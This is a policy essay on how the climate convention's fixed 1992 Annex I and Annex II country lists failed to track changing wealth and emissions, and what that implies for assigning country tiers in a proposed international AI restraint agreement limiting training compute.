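# The climate treaty's fixed 1992 country lists and what they teach about country tiers in AI restraint

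## The 1992 country lists and the AI agreements they are compared with

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the treaty under which nearly all the world's governments negotiate about global warming. Diplomats finished its text in New York on 9 May 1992, governments began signing it the next month at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. By 2022 it had 198 parties (197 states and the European Union). The treaty's stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body.

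The drafters attached two lists of countries to the treaty, and a party's duties depend on whether it is on them. The lists have barely changed since, although China, South Korea and the Gulf states, which are on neither, have grown rich or become large emitters. An international agreement to limit advanced AI would also have to cover countries of very unequal ability, and its drafters might use lists too.

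### A shared duty, unequally divided

The lists are based on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty to act, but not an equal one. Under Article 3.1 of the treaty, which refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", developed countries should therefore take the lead (United Nations, 1992).

The governments gave their reasons in the preamble. Developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per head in developing countries were still relatively low. They also predicted there that developing countries' share of global emissions would grow as those countries met their social and development needs. But they did not say how much growth, in emissions or in income, would change a country's duties.

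A principle of this kind assigns no duties to any country until there is a rule for sorting countries. The drafters chose a named list, which creates a tier (a category of countries that have the same duties) by naming its members. They could instead have written a threshold rule, which is a measurable test, such as income per head, that any country could start or stop meeting. Article 1 of the convention defines nine terms, including "reservoir" and "sink", but not "developed country".

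### Annex I, Annex II and everyone else

Annex I lists the industrialised countries and former communist economies that took on specific duties to limit their emissions. According to *Parties & Observers*, a short guide by the UNFCCC secretariat, these are the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992, plus Russia, the Baltic states and several central and eastern European countries then moving to a market economy. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich market economies. Russia's government gave the same account of the lists' origin when it asked for regular reviews of the lists in the UNFCCC document *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)* (2011).

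The United Nations (1992) edition of the annexes, which notes later amendments, lists 43 entries in Annex I, 14 of them economies in transition. Thirty-five of the entries date from 1992. The eight added later are Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and four successor states of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

Annex II lists the Annex I parties that must also provide climate finance. Its 24 entries are the European Economic Community and countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992. It leaves out the transition economies. Turkey was on the list until an amendment removed it in 2002.

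Every party not named in Annex I is a non-Annex I country, and the treaty has no separate list of such countries. About 155 parties are in this group, and they have little else in common. China, India, South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia share the category with the world's least developed countries, of which the UNFCCC counted 49.

The treaty gives some countries more duties than others, but those in Article 4.1 apply to all parties. Each party must publish an inventory of its emissions, adopt and update national programmes for limiting them and for adapting to climate change, cooperate on technology, research and education, and report to the Conference of the Parties. Article 4.1 sets no numerical targets for these duties.

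Article 4.2 adds a duty for Annex I parties alone to adopt national policies to limit their emissions and to report on them in detail. Each party's first report was due within six months of the convention's entry into force for it. The reports also had to cover projected emissions, "with the aim of returning" these to 1990 levels, and a neighbouring clause mentions the end of the decade. This aim was weaker than an obligation, and the drafters softened it further by referring to each party's starting point, economic structure and need for growth. In Article 4.6 they gave the transition economies extra latitude, including over the baseline for measuring their emissions.

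Article 4.3 requires Annex II members to provide "new and additional" finance for the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed full incremental cost of the measures those countries take under Article 4.1. Incremental cost is what a country spends on the climate-friendly option beyond what it would have spent anyway. Further paragraphs require Annex II members to help with adaptation and access to technology. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on how far developed countries deliver the finance and technology. A country that left the non-Annex I group would therefore take on new duties and could lose a claim to support.

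### From a soft aim to binding targets

In 1992 the groups' obligations differed only modestly, apart from finance. The gap widened at the first Conference of the Parties, held in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. Governments there agreed that the existing Annex I commitments were inadequate, as India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) recorded, and opened negotiations on stronger ones. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, provided for numerical limits on Annex I emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. It also excluded any new commitments for non-Annex I countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks. Developing countries had refused binding limits, citing the historical responsibility of the Annex I countries and their own poverty, as India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change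 COP-1* relates. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, turned the mandate into law. It set binding targets for every party then in Annex I except Turkey and Belarus, and none for non-Annex I countries. Together, the parties with targets were to bring their emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012.

The lists gained much of their force after governments had drawn them up. In 1992, a country on Annex I but not Annex II took on a reporting duty and a loosely worded aim. Five years later, governments agreed to legal caps on emissions for most Annex I countries and for no others. The 2015 Paris Agreement moved away from this arrangement by letting each country choose its own target, but by then the division had shaped climate negotiations for two decades.

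### What an AI restraint agreement would limit

An AI restraint agreement is a proposed international agreement to limit, pause or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement is in force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has published a full draft of one. Its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), acknowledged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for it did not yet exist.

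Calls for international action have continued. In September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have dealt with global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. That month, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal work on regulating the technology in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. World leaders at the United Nations spoke of pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those words but said the situation required practical solutions.

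The proposals start by limiting training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a large AI model's internal numbers until it performs well on huge quantities of data. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", treats training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do, so its plan would block runs above a critical amount. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that several models of 2025 had already passed.

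A cap on computation does little unless inspectors can find the machines that perform it. Scher and colleagues would therefore have governments locate existing AI chips, track the production of new ones, and keep every sizeable cluster in a monitored facility. Their cut-off for a sizeable cluster is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Deployment, the use of a finished model, is another candidate. The draft concentrates on training and leaves today's models in use. But its drafters accept that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use too, by more invasive means.

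### Why drafters would reach for tiers

Most governments have no large training run to stop. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), and they make those two countries the first members of the council that would govern the agreement, with room for others later. Their cap on training is the same for every country, so the two would have more power than other countries but the same duties. A treaty could easily set different duties too. Inspection costs money and exposes secrets, so negotiators could get a treaty sooner if they required it only in countries that have the chips. Other governments could add a fairness argument familiar to climate negotiators, that they did not create the danger and should not have to give up the benefits of a technology they have barely begun to use. A drafter who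 wanted many signatures might well offer these governments light duties and some help, and write the heavy duties for a few named countries.

A halt has to hold everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far the most advanced AI of the time was from superintelligence. Still, if the estimates are even approximately right, a list of the countries that matter could be out of date before a treaty's first review conference.

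The warning that people draw from the climate lists can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Tiers fit capability on the day of signing.** Negotiators sort countries by what they can see, and in 1992 they could see who belonged to the OECD. In an AI agreement they would see who had the chips and the leading companies.

2. **Capability shifts.** Countries grow richer, buy chips and train engineers. In AI the methods improve too: Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP on signing day would take about 4 × 10²¹, and many more countries could afford it. Their draft restricts research partly to stop this, so the premise is weaker for an agreement that succeeds in doing so.

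3. **Countries with lighter duties resist change.** Reclassification, the move from one tier to another, would cost them money or freedom of action, and they will refuse it if the treaty allows them to. Of the three premises this is the one over which drafters have most control, since they write the amendment rules.

4. **Therefore the agreement comes to bind the wrong countries.** Heavy duties stay with the countries that led at the start, while some that have since caught up remain lightly bound. For the climate, the damage from such a mismatch builds up with each year's emissions. For AI, if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a single lightly bound country that built it would be enough to defeat the agreement.

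## Three reasons for unequal duties, and where the lists stopped matching them

Claiming that the climate lists came to bind the wrong countries requires a standard for which countries they should bind. Climate negotiators have argued from three: responsibility for past harm, present ability to act, and need for development. These standards give the same answer for most countries, but they conflict for the countries that negotiators argue about.

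### Responsibility, ability and need

One reason for unequal duties is responsibility for past emissions. Carbon dioxide persists in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so what a Manchester mill emitted in 1860 still warms the planet a little, and a country that has emitted more has done more of the damage. It should therefore cut first and pay more, even if it has since become poor. Analysts disagree about when to start counting. Some count only from 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, published its first report and governments could no longer claim ignorance. Others count from 1850, because emissions cause the same warming whether or not the emitter knew about it.

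Ability concerns only what a country can do now. Cutting emissions takes money, engineers and a competent state, and a country that has them can do more with less sacrifice, whether it grew rich in the nineteenth century or last decade, and whether or not it burned coal to do so.

A country's need for development is a reason to give it lighter duties or help. Poor countries still have homes, roads and power stations to build, and in 1992 the cheap way to build them used coal and oil. The Indian think tank CEEW says developing countries must have enough of the remaining carbon budget (what the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit) to end poverty. This reason applies only while the poverty lasts, and some who give it accept that it has limits. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2008), which published a proposal for "greenhouse development rights", said it was already too late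 to talk of cuts in Annex I countries alone.

All three reasons appear in the climate convention, with responsibilities and capabilities in its central principle and development needs in its preamble. But the drafters did not specify how much weight to give each one, or how to treat a country that was rich but had emitted little, or poor but had emitted a great deal.

### The OECD as a stand-in

The drafters based the list on OECD membership and added the former communist economies. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, describe the Annex I countries as those that governments in 1992 recognised as historically responsible for most emissions and wealthy enough to bear most of the cost. OECD membership thus served as a proxy for both responsibility and ability, and countries outside the OECD were treated as being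 in need.

The lists sorted countries roughly but quite well in 1992. The Annex I countries then had 22 per cent of the world's people and 61 per cent of its historical carbon dioxide emissions, according to *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, a Carbon Brief analysis by Evans and Viisainen (2024). The Annex II countries had 66 per cent of the world's economic output in 1990, adjusted for purchasing power, according to *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* by Lemmet (2026), a former French ambassador for the environment. A more careful test would probably have picked most of the same countries.

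A test of wealth would not have picked all the listed countries. Lemmet points out that some oil producers outside Annex I were already richer per head than some Annex II members. So was Singapore, where output per head in 1991 was $14,502, compared with $14,087 in Ireland and $10,047 in Greece, according to HistorySaid's *Singapore*. Turkey was much poorer than any of these countries but went onto both lists because it belonged to the OECD. OECD membership did not remain the rule, however. Mexico joined in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, and both stayed outside Annex I.

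Joyeeta Gupta, a scholar of climate policy, called the OECD-based division "amateurish" and said that "there were no clear criteria" for it, in a passage from *A history of international climate change policy* (2010) that Castro and colleagues quote. Gupta thought this had become a major stumbling block, because some countries resisted being in Annex I (Turkey spent years trying to leave) and others were later reluctant to change their status.

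The word is perhaps unfair, since the stand-in fitted most countries well in 1992. The complaint about criteria is harder to answer. With a stated criterion, governments could at least have seen when a country no longer met it. Castro and colleagues note that the convention provided for reviews of the lists but contained no principle of graduation, the move to heavier duties or less support as a country grows richer or more capable. But a stated criterion would have forced governments to choose between responsibility, ability and need in 1992, and they might not have been able to agree.

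### Seven hard cases

The table below compares seven disputed countries with Greece, an Annex II member. The older figures are output per head in 1992, or 1991 for Singapore and Qatar, from HistorySaid. The newer ones are gross national income per head in 2025, from the World Bank. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so they are better for comparing countries than for measuring growth.

Most of the emissions shares come from *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026), written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. These shares cover all greenhouse gases, including those from clearing forests. The entries for Ukraine cover only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and are based on the total of 31 billion tonnes in The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since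 1850* (2026). The last column gives approximate figures for each country's emissions since 1850 divided by its present population.

| Country | Status | Income per head, 1991–92 | Income per head, 2025 | Share of world emissions since 1850 | Tonnes since 1850 per present inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | non-Annex I | under $6,600 | $14,230 | 12.6% | 320 |
| India | non-Annex I | under $6,600 | $2,760 | 4.9% | 120 |
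| South Korea | non-Annex I | $8,387 | $37,880 | 0.7% | 490 |
| Singapore | non-Annex I | $14,502 | $81,760 | under 1% | – |
| Qatar | non-Annex I | $15,133 | $74,330 | under 1% | – |
| Turkey | Annex I | under $6,600 | $16,300 | 0.7% | 300 |
| Ukraine | Annex I | under $6,600 | $5,510 | 1.7% (fossil CO2) | 800 (fossil CO2) |
| Greece | Annex II | $11,021 | $25,360 | – | – |

Singapore and Qatar are the easiest to judge. Both were richer than Greece when the treaty opened for signature and are about three times as rich as Greece now, so neither ability nor need explains their exemption. Their total contribution to warming is small, but they are small countries, and Qatar's emissions per head in 2024 were the highest in the world, at 41.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025).

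South Korea was a middling case in 1992 but no longer is. Its income per head is within $500 of Japan's, and Japan has been in Annex II from the start. Their emissions were already close in 1995, at 8.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head in South Korea and 9.1 in Japan, according to World Bank data in PBEC's *World Development Indicators*.

India has emitted more since 1850 than Germany (3.3 per cent) or the United Kingdom (2.8 per cent), but its population is so large that its total per person is less than a tenth of Britain's. It is also still poor, and its place outside Annex I looks right on both need and ability.

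China emitted 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head in 1995 and had an income per head of $780 in 1999, so neither measure would have put it in the upper tier in 1992. It now emits about 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and Lemmet puts its annual emissions per head at one and a half times those of the European Union. But its cumulative emissions per inhabitant since 1850 are about the same as those of Turkey, which is in Annex I.

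Ukraine is in the opposite position to Singapore. Soviet-era factories and power stations left it with total fossil-fuel emissions not far below Canada's 36 billion tonnes, which is a reason to keep it in Annex I. But its income per head, which war has depressed, is now well below China's or Brazil's. A country can therefore belong in the upper tier for its past emissions and in the lower one for its current income, but under a treaty with one list it can be in only one of them.

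### An income threshold at Greece's level

Suppose the drafters had written a threshold rule for climate finance instead of Annex II, requiring any country richer than the poorest existing contributor to contribute too. The poorest contributor today is Greece. In the World Bank's ranking for 2025 (or the latest year with data), 14 parties to the convention outside Annex I rank above Greece: Singapore, Qatar, Israel, San Marino, Andorra, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, South Korea, the Bahamas, Saudi Arabia, Brunei, Bahrain, Guyana and Barbados.

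Lemmet made the same comparison using gross domestic product per head in 2024 and counted ten countries richer than Greece. So were 14 Annex I countries that had no duty to pay, mostly former communist economies. The rule would therefore have doubled the number of donors to 48.

The answer depends on the benchmark as well as the measure of income. If Greece left the list, the poorest member would be Portugal, at $29,930, and Bahrain, Guyana and Barbados would no longer exceed the benchmark. In 1992 the benchmark would have been far lower, because Turkey was still in Annex II. South Korea, Oman, Libya and Argentina would all have exceeded it on the day of signing, which suggests that no government at the time thought of the list as an income test.

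China's income per person is far below Greece's, but only $145 short of $14,375, the line above which the World Bank counts a country as high-income. Using the World Bank's line might bring China in within a year or two. Using Greece's income would bring in Barbados but leave out China, the world's largest emitter, perhaps for decades. Both lines are reasonable measures of wealth, but they weren't designed to identify the countries whose emissions matter most.

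### Who emitted what since 1850

Cumulative emissions are the relevant figures for responsibility, and Beynon and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison of them. They tested the common belief that developed countries caused most of climate change. In an informal poll of several dozen colleagues and contacts, nearly everyone had guessed that the 23 Annex II countries alone produced at least 60 per cent of emissions since 1850.

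They converted all gases in the main international datasets into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect, usually over a century. They then added up each country's emissions from 1850 to 2024 and grouped the countries by treaty category. They did this for carbon dioxide alone and for all greenhouse gases, each with and without emissions from land use such as forest clearance. They also used a separate estimate of how much each country has raised the global temperature, which gives less weight to old methane emissions because methane lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere.

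| Measure | Annex I share | Annex II share |
|---|---|---|
| All gases with land use, since 1850 | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Contribution to warming, since 1850 | 46% | 34% |
| Carbon dioxide without land use, since 1850 | 62% | 49% |
| All gases with land use, since 1990 | 36–39% | 29–32% |

On the broadest measure, the countries in Annex I and those outside it have each produced about half of the world total. The non-Annex I half is very unevenly spread. Nine large economies (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and South Korea) account for about 30 per cent of the world total, and more than 100 poorer countries and small island states account for 14 to 16 per cent. India is counted in both groups.

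Two common objections change the Annex I share less than one might expect. Attributing everything the colonies emitted under colonial rule to Britain, France and the other colonial powers raises the share to 55 or 56 per cent. Counting emissions where goods are consumed rather than where they are made adds perhaps two or three percentage points.

The choice of gases and dates matters much more. Someone can raise the rich countries' share by leaving out forests and methane, or lower it by counting only from 1990. Even so, no row of the table supports the figure of over 75 per cent that CEEW cites from a 2015 source. Beynon and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their datasets agree closely on each group's share, though they can differ by more than 30 per cent on total emissions. But they also say that the datasets draw largely on the same underlying data and on one another, so the agreement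 is weaker confirmation than it looks. The land-use figures are especially unreliable, since the IPCC put the uncertainty on carbon dioxide from land use at plus or minus 70 per cent.

*Not Fit for Purpose*, a shorter companion piece from the Center for Global Development, concludes that the two-way division is no longer fair. It says that treating the big emerging economies like poor countries with low emissions makes no sense and is worst for the poor countries. It also calls rich countries' own efforts "woefully inadequate".

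### The same emissions, divided by people

The main reply to the case against the lists starts from the fact that half of all emissions is still a large share for the Annex I countries, which had 17 per cent of the world's population in 2024. Evans and Viisainen calculated that China's historical carbon dioxide emissions overtook those of the 27 EU countries in 2023, at 312 billion tonnes to 303 billion. Per present inhabitant, historical emissions were 227 tonnes in China, 682 in the EU and 1,570 in the United States. These figures are lower than those in the country table because they leave out other gases. In Carbon Brief's *World's biggest historic polluter*, Evans (2026) put the American figure at about 25 times India's. The same website's *Revealed* assigned colonial emissions to the ruling powers, which gave the United Kingdom 1,922 tonnes per person and India 52.

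Hickel (2020) went further in *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown*, counting only emissions above a country's fair share as its responsibility. The fair shares came from giving everyone an equal right to a safe global quantity of emissions. By 2015 the Annex I countries had produced 90 per cent of the world's excess, and the United States alone 40 per cent. People sometimes misquote these figures as shares of total emissions. The analysis stops in 2015, and Hickel expected China to exceed its fair share soon.

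Beynon and colleagues reject cumulative emissions per head as a measure of a country's responsibility because the climate responds to total emissions. They also compare two countries with equal emissions per head, one with a million people and the other with a billion. If the two count as equally responsible and split a bill equally, each person in the small country pays a thousand times as much as each person in the large one.

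That is a good argument against using the measure to divide a bill between countries. It is weaker against using it to decide which tier a country belongs in, because there is no bill to divide yet. Totals have their own flaw for assigning tiers. If China split into thirty states, each would look far less responsible than China does now, though nobody's emissions would have changed. Beynon and colleagues also found that Annex I's share was even lower when they added up countries' per-head figures, but they explain that this is partly because the group contains fewer countries. The averages in their annex are more informative. Across everyone who has lived since 1850, Annex I countries emitted 12.7 tonnes per person per year, and the rest of the world 4.4.

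Emissions per person do not justify every exemption, however. By the shares that Beynon and colleagues report, Brazil, with its long history of forest clearance, has emitted roughly 820 tonnes per present inhabitant. Japan and Italy, which are both in Annex II, have emitted about 670 and 610.

Whether the list is out of date depends on what it is for. It still reflects responsibility per person fairly well for China and India, but badly for Brazil. It has been wrong about ability to pay for Singapore and Qatar from the beginning, and for South Korea for many years. It is also a poor guide to need, since it puts Qatar in the same group as Burundi. Some analysts combine these criteria. In *Who Should Pay?*, Beynon (2023) combined historical emissions with income and found a case for new donors to provide 20 to 30 per cent of climate finance, with China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the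 larger ones. The United States would still owe at least 40 per cent in virtually every version. A list revised this way would be longer, but the old contributors would still pay most of the money.

### Capability and need without a history

An AI restraint agreement would start with almost no history of this kind. The catastrophe that Scher and colleagues want to prevent has not happened, and there is no equivalent of 175 years of emissions to divide up. A government without any leading AI companies could still say that it did not create the danger. But that claim is about who is running the risk now, and it would stop being true once the country's own companies joined in, so in practice it is close to a claim about capability.

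Capability in climate policy means being able to afford to help, but in AI it may mean being able to build the dangerous system, and the countries that can do each are not always the same. Norway has a higher income per head than the United States and could easily pay for inspectors, but the most advanced models don't come from there. The Greek income threshold would put Barbados in the upper tier of an AI agreement and China in the lower one. That might be a defensible way to share the costs, but it would be an absurd way to decide whose data centres need inspecting.

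Need is harder to apply to AI than to emissions. In 1992 a poor country could not easily get electricity without emissions, so its need for development led directly to an exemption from limits. A poor country that wants AI for its clinics and schools has to use good models, but it does not obviously have to train the largest ones. Its need would support a claim to access, cheap computing or technical help, but not by itself a right to exceed the cap. Some governments will reject that distinction, and may say that relying on another country's models is also a form of underdevelopment, particularly if the supplier can cut them off. If they are right, need becomes an argument for letting more countries build advanced AI, while capability is the reason for watching each one that does, and a single list of countries could not serve both purposes.

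## Why a country could be moved only with its consent

The list fitted most countries in 1992, and governments could have kept it accurate by updating it. The climate convention gave them three ways to do this: one scheduled review, a procedure for amending the annexes, and a clause that lets a country volunteer for heavier duties. Governments have used all three, but only for countries that asked to move.

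### The review, the amendment procedure and the right to refuse

Article 4.2(f) required the Conference of the Parties to review the lists by 31 December 1998 and decide on any amendments "with the approval of the Party concerned". The drafters set no date for another review and stated no criterion for reviewers to apply. *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019) explains that the negotiators could have sorted countries by economic output, historical emissions or emissions per head, but chose OECD membership largely because it was simple and fairly unambiguous. This spared them from judging whether a country was developed, but a later reviewer would have had to make that judgement.

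Parties could still change the lists after the deadline. Articles 15 and 16 contain a general procedure for amending annexes, and any party can start it in any year. The UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* gives the first three steps, and Article 16 adds the fourth.

1. A party proposes a change, and the secretariat sends the text to all parties at least six months before the conference that will consider it.
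2. At the conference, the parties make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If those efforts fail, the parties can adopt the change "as a last resort" by a three-fourths majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count.
4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties of the change. Six months later it takes effect for every party except those that have refused it in writing.

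A country can refuse to be moved even after it has lost a vote. The approval requirement is in the review clause and not in Articles 15 and 16, so a lawyer could argue that three-fourths of the parties can now put Singapore, for example, into Annex I without its approval. Even then, Singapore would have six months to reject the amendment in writing to the Secretary-General, and under Article 16.3 the amendment would not enter into force for it. An AI restraint agreement that copied this clause would have a serious gap, because the country most likely to refuse a move to the upper tier is the one whose new capability prompted the move.

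A country that wants heavier duties can take them on without an amendment. Under Article 4.2(g), it can declare itself bound by the Annex I commitments on emissions policies and reporting, and no other government has to agree. The declaration does not add the country's name to either annex, and it brings no duty to pay. It also does not give the country an emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, because those targets are in a separate list, the protocol's Annex B, which has its own amendment procedure.

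### How many votes a move would take

Suppose that governments did vote on moving a country. The convention has 198 parties but only 197 votes, because the European Union cannot add a vote to those of its member states. If all 197 are cast, a three-fourths majority is 148, so fifty votes against would defeat the amendment. Annex I lists 42 countries and the EU. Even if all 42 voted in favour, the amendment would still need the votes of 106 of the 155 non-Annex I countries, or 68 per cent of them.

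Since abstentions do not count, fewer votes are needed when fewer countries vote for or against. The table assumes that all 42 Annex I countries vote in favour.

| Non-Annex I countries voting | Total votes | Votes needed | Needed from non-Annex I | Votes against that would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 197 | 148 | 106 | 50 |
| 100 | 142 | 107 | 65 | 36 |
| 50 | 92 | 69 | 27 | 24 |

The Annex I countries could amend the annexes on their own only if no more than 14 countries voted against them. The non-Annex I countries, if united, would have almost 79 per cent of the votes and could amend the annexes without any Annex I votes, although any country they tried to move could still opt out.

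### The voting rules that governments never adopted

Governments have avoided testing this arithmetic with a vote. Article 7.3 required the first Conference of the Parties, in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure, including rules for decisions on which the treaty set no majority, but governments could not agree on the majorities. According to Depledge, a key obstacle was that oil-exporting developing countries insisted on consensus for every decision. Each conference since has applied the draft rules except Rule 42, on voting, which still contains several alternatives in brackets. Almost every substantive decision therefore needs consensus, including any decision to adopt a voting rule.

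Consensus has no formal definition in the climate talks. Delegates generally take it to mean that nobody formally objects, and the chair judges whether that is so. At Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries stopped the conference from adopting its main political text. A year later in Cancún, the chair overruled Bolivia, the only objector, on the grounds that consensus is different from unanimity. At Doha in 2012, the chair gavelled through an extension of the Kyoto Protocol, although Russia, Belarus and Ukraine complained that the chair had not recognised their requests to speak. So one small country may be unable to stop a decision, but a handful of countries usually can.

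Amendments to the annexes are an exception in law, because the treaty specifies the majority needed to pass them. In practice, governments have treated them like other decisions. Depledge found governments reluctant to force a vote even where the treaty permits one. At the Durban conference in 2011, Russia said it would request a vote on its own proposal about the lists, but most parties preferred to keep talking.

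One reason may be that rich countries could expect to lose votes about money if voting became normal. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed writing majority voting into the convention as a last resort, but not for finance. According to Raman and Zhu's *Interesting discussion on decision making process in the UNFCCC*, Saudi Arabia replied at the 2013 Warsaw conference that if voting was helpful, it should apply to finance too. China, India and Bolivia also defended consensus, as did Australia, more mildly. Mexico said governments should not be afraid of voting.

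Governments have still not agreed on how to make decisions. Consultations at the 2025 conference in Belém, where youth organisations pressed for majority decisions, ended without consensus (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Governments failed to agree again at the next conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The item passed automatically to the following year's agenda under Rule 16 of the same unadopted rules.

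### The countries that asked to move

The scheduled review took place at Kyoto in December 1997, a year before the deadline. The conference deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, and added the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. The parties noted in the decision, the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*, that the countries concerned had approved. The change took effect in August 1998. None of these countries was a large emitter, and nobody had a strong reason to object.

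Turkey's case was much harder. It objected to its place on both lists, saying it was at an earlier stage of development than the other Annex I countries and had emitted less. It refused to sign or ratify the convention. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed on its behalf that it be deleted from both annexes, but the parties could not agree at Kyoto or at the next two conferences. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Proposals to amend the lists in annexes I and II* describes "extensive" consultations by one conference president, also without result.

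Turkey succeeded only after it asked for less. At The Hague in 2000, its environment minister offered to stay in Annex I if the parties removed Turkey from Annex II and recognised its early stage of industrialisation. The parties accepted most of this at Marrakesh on 9 November 2001. The UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001) deleted Turkey from the list of countries that must pay and invited parties to recognise its "special circumstances" within Annex I. Turkey then joined the convention.

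The compromise left Turkey with no duty to provide climate finance and no right to receive it. After the Paris Agreement, Turkey asked for access to the Green Climate Fund, the main fund set up under the convention, and to the convention's technology centre. Talks on the request ended in 2017 without agreement. In 2018 Turkey formally proposed its own removal from Annex I. The proposal failed, and the parties had to take it off the formal agenda to prevent a wider quarrel over countries with special circumstances. The agenda for the 2026 conference, which Turkey hosted, has no item on Turkey's status.

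Other governments' reluctance to let Turkey shed duties is easy to understand, but they also failed to agree when Kazakhstan asked to take duties on. In 1999 Kazakhstan proposed adding itself to Annex I, and the conference president could not find a consensus. In June 2000 it instead used Article 4.2(g) to notify the Secretary-General that it intended to be bound by the Annex I commitments. The Kyoto Protocol's definition made it an Annex I party under the protocol as a result, but it remained outside Annex I under the convention. Kazakhstan asked for its amendment to go back on the agenda for 2001, but the proposal never won enough support.

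Argentina tried to take on a duty without asking to join Annex I. When it hosted the 1998 conference, it announced that it would adopt a voluntary emissions target, and the next year it proposed one that would vary with the size of its economy. But the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol had already rejected a provision for voluntary targets by developing countries, so the protocol had no way to include Argentina's target, and it never became binding.

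Belarus had no Kyoto target because it joined the convention only after governments had adopted the protocol. It later asked for one, and after much bargaining over the number, the protocol's parties adopted an amendment to give it one in Nairobi in November 2006. The amendment needed acceptance by three-fourths of the parties to enter into force. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* lists 30 acceptances and marks the amendment as not yet in force, although the protocol's first target period ended in 2012.

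*The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) examines the cases of Turkey, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Countries could in principle move voluntarily between the annexes, but these three had mixed experiences when they tried, which the paper attributes to onerous procedures, contentious politics and concerns over environmental integrity. The environmental concern was probably about the generous targets that former Soviet economies could obtain. Their emissions had collapsed in the 1990s, and a country with a target far above its actual emissions could sell the difference to others without cutting anything. Depledge took this concern seriously but still argued for making Annex B easier to amend, to bring in new participants and narrow the political divide between the two groups.

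### Malta, Cyprus and the claim that nobody crossed

Malta's request to join Annex I met little difficulty in the year the study appeared. In the UNFCCC's *Proposal from Malta to amend Annex I to the Convention* (2009), the Maltese government explained that it had joined the European Union and wanted the same legal status as the other member states in Annex I. It said that its reasons were unique to Malta and that it did not intend to set itself apart from other parties. The parties agreed to the request in Copenhagen that December, though they failed to adopt the conference's main text.

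Cyprus followed in 2011 with the same argument and the EU as co-sponsor, but it stood to lose credits by joining Annex I. It was hosting projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, through which emission cuts in non-Annex I countries earned credits that Annex I countries could buy. In the UNFCCC's *Proposal from Cyprus and the European Union to amend Annex I* (2011), the two sponsors asked for a delay until 1 January 2013, so that Cyprus would keep its credits for cuts made before then. The parties agreed. According to the UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex I* (2011), they told the secretariat not to pass on the amendment before 1 July 2012, so the six-month waiting period could not end before 1 January 2013.

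Some countries have crossed from the developing side of the division to the developed side, although some papers on the climate talks say that none ever has, which is wrong if read literally. Cyprus described itself in its letter as a non-Annex I party, and it is now in Annex I, as is Malta. Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco were also outside Annex I before 1997.

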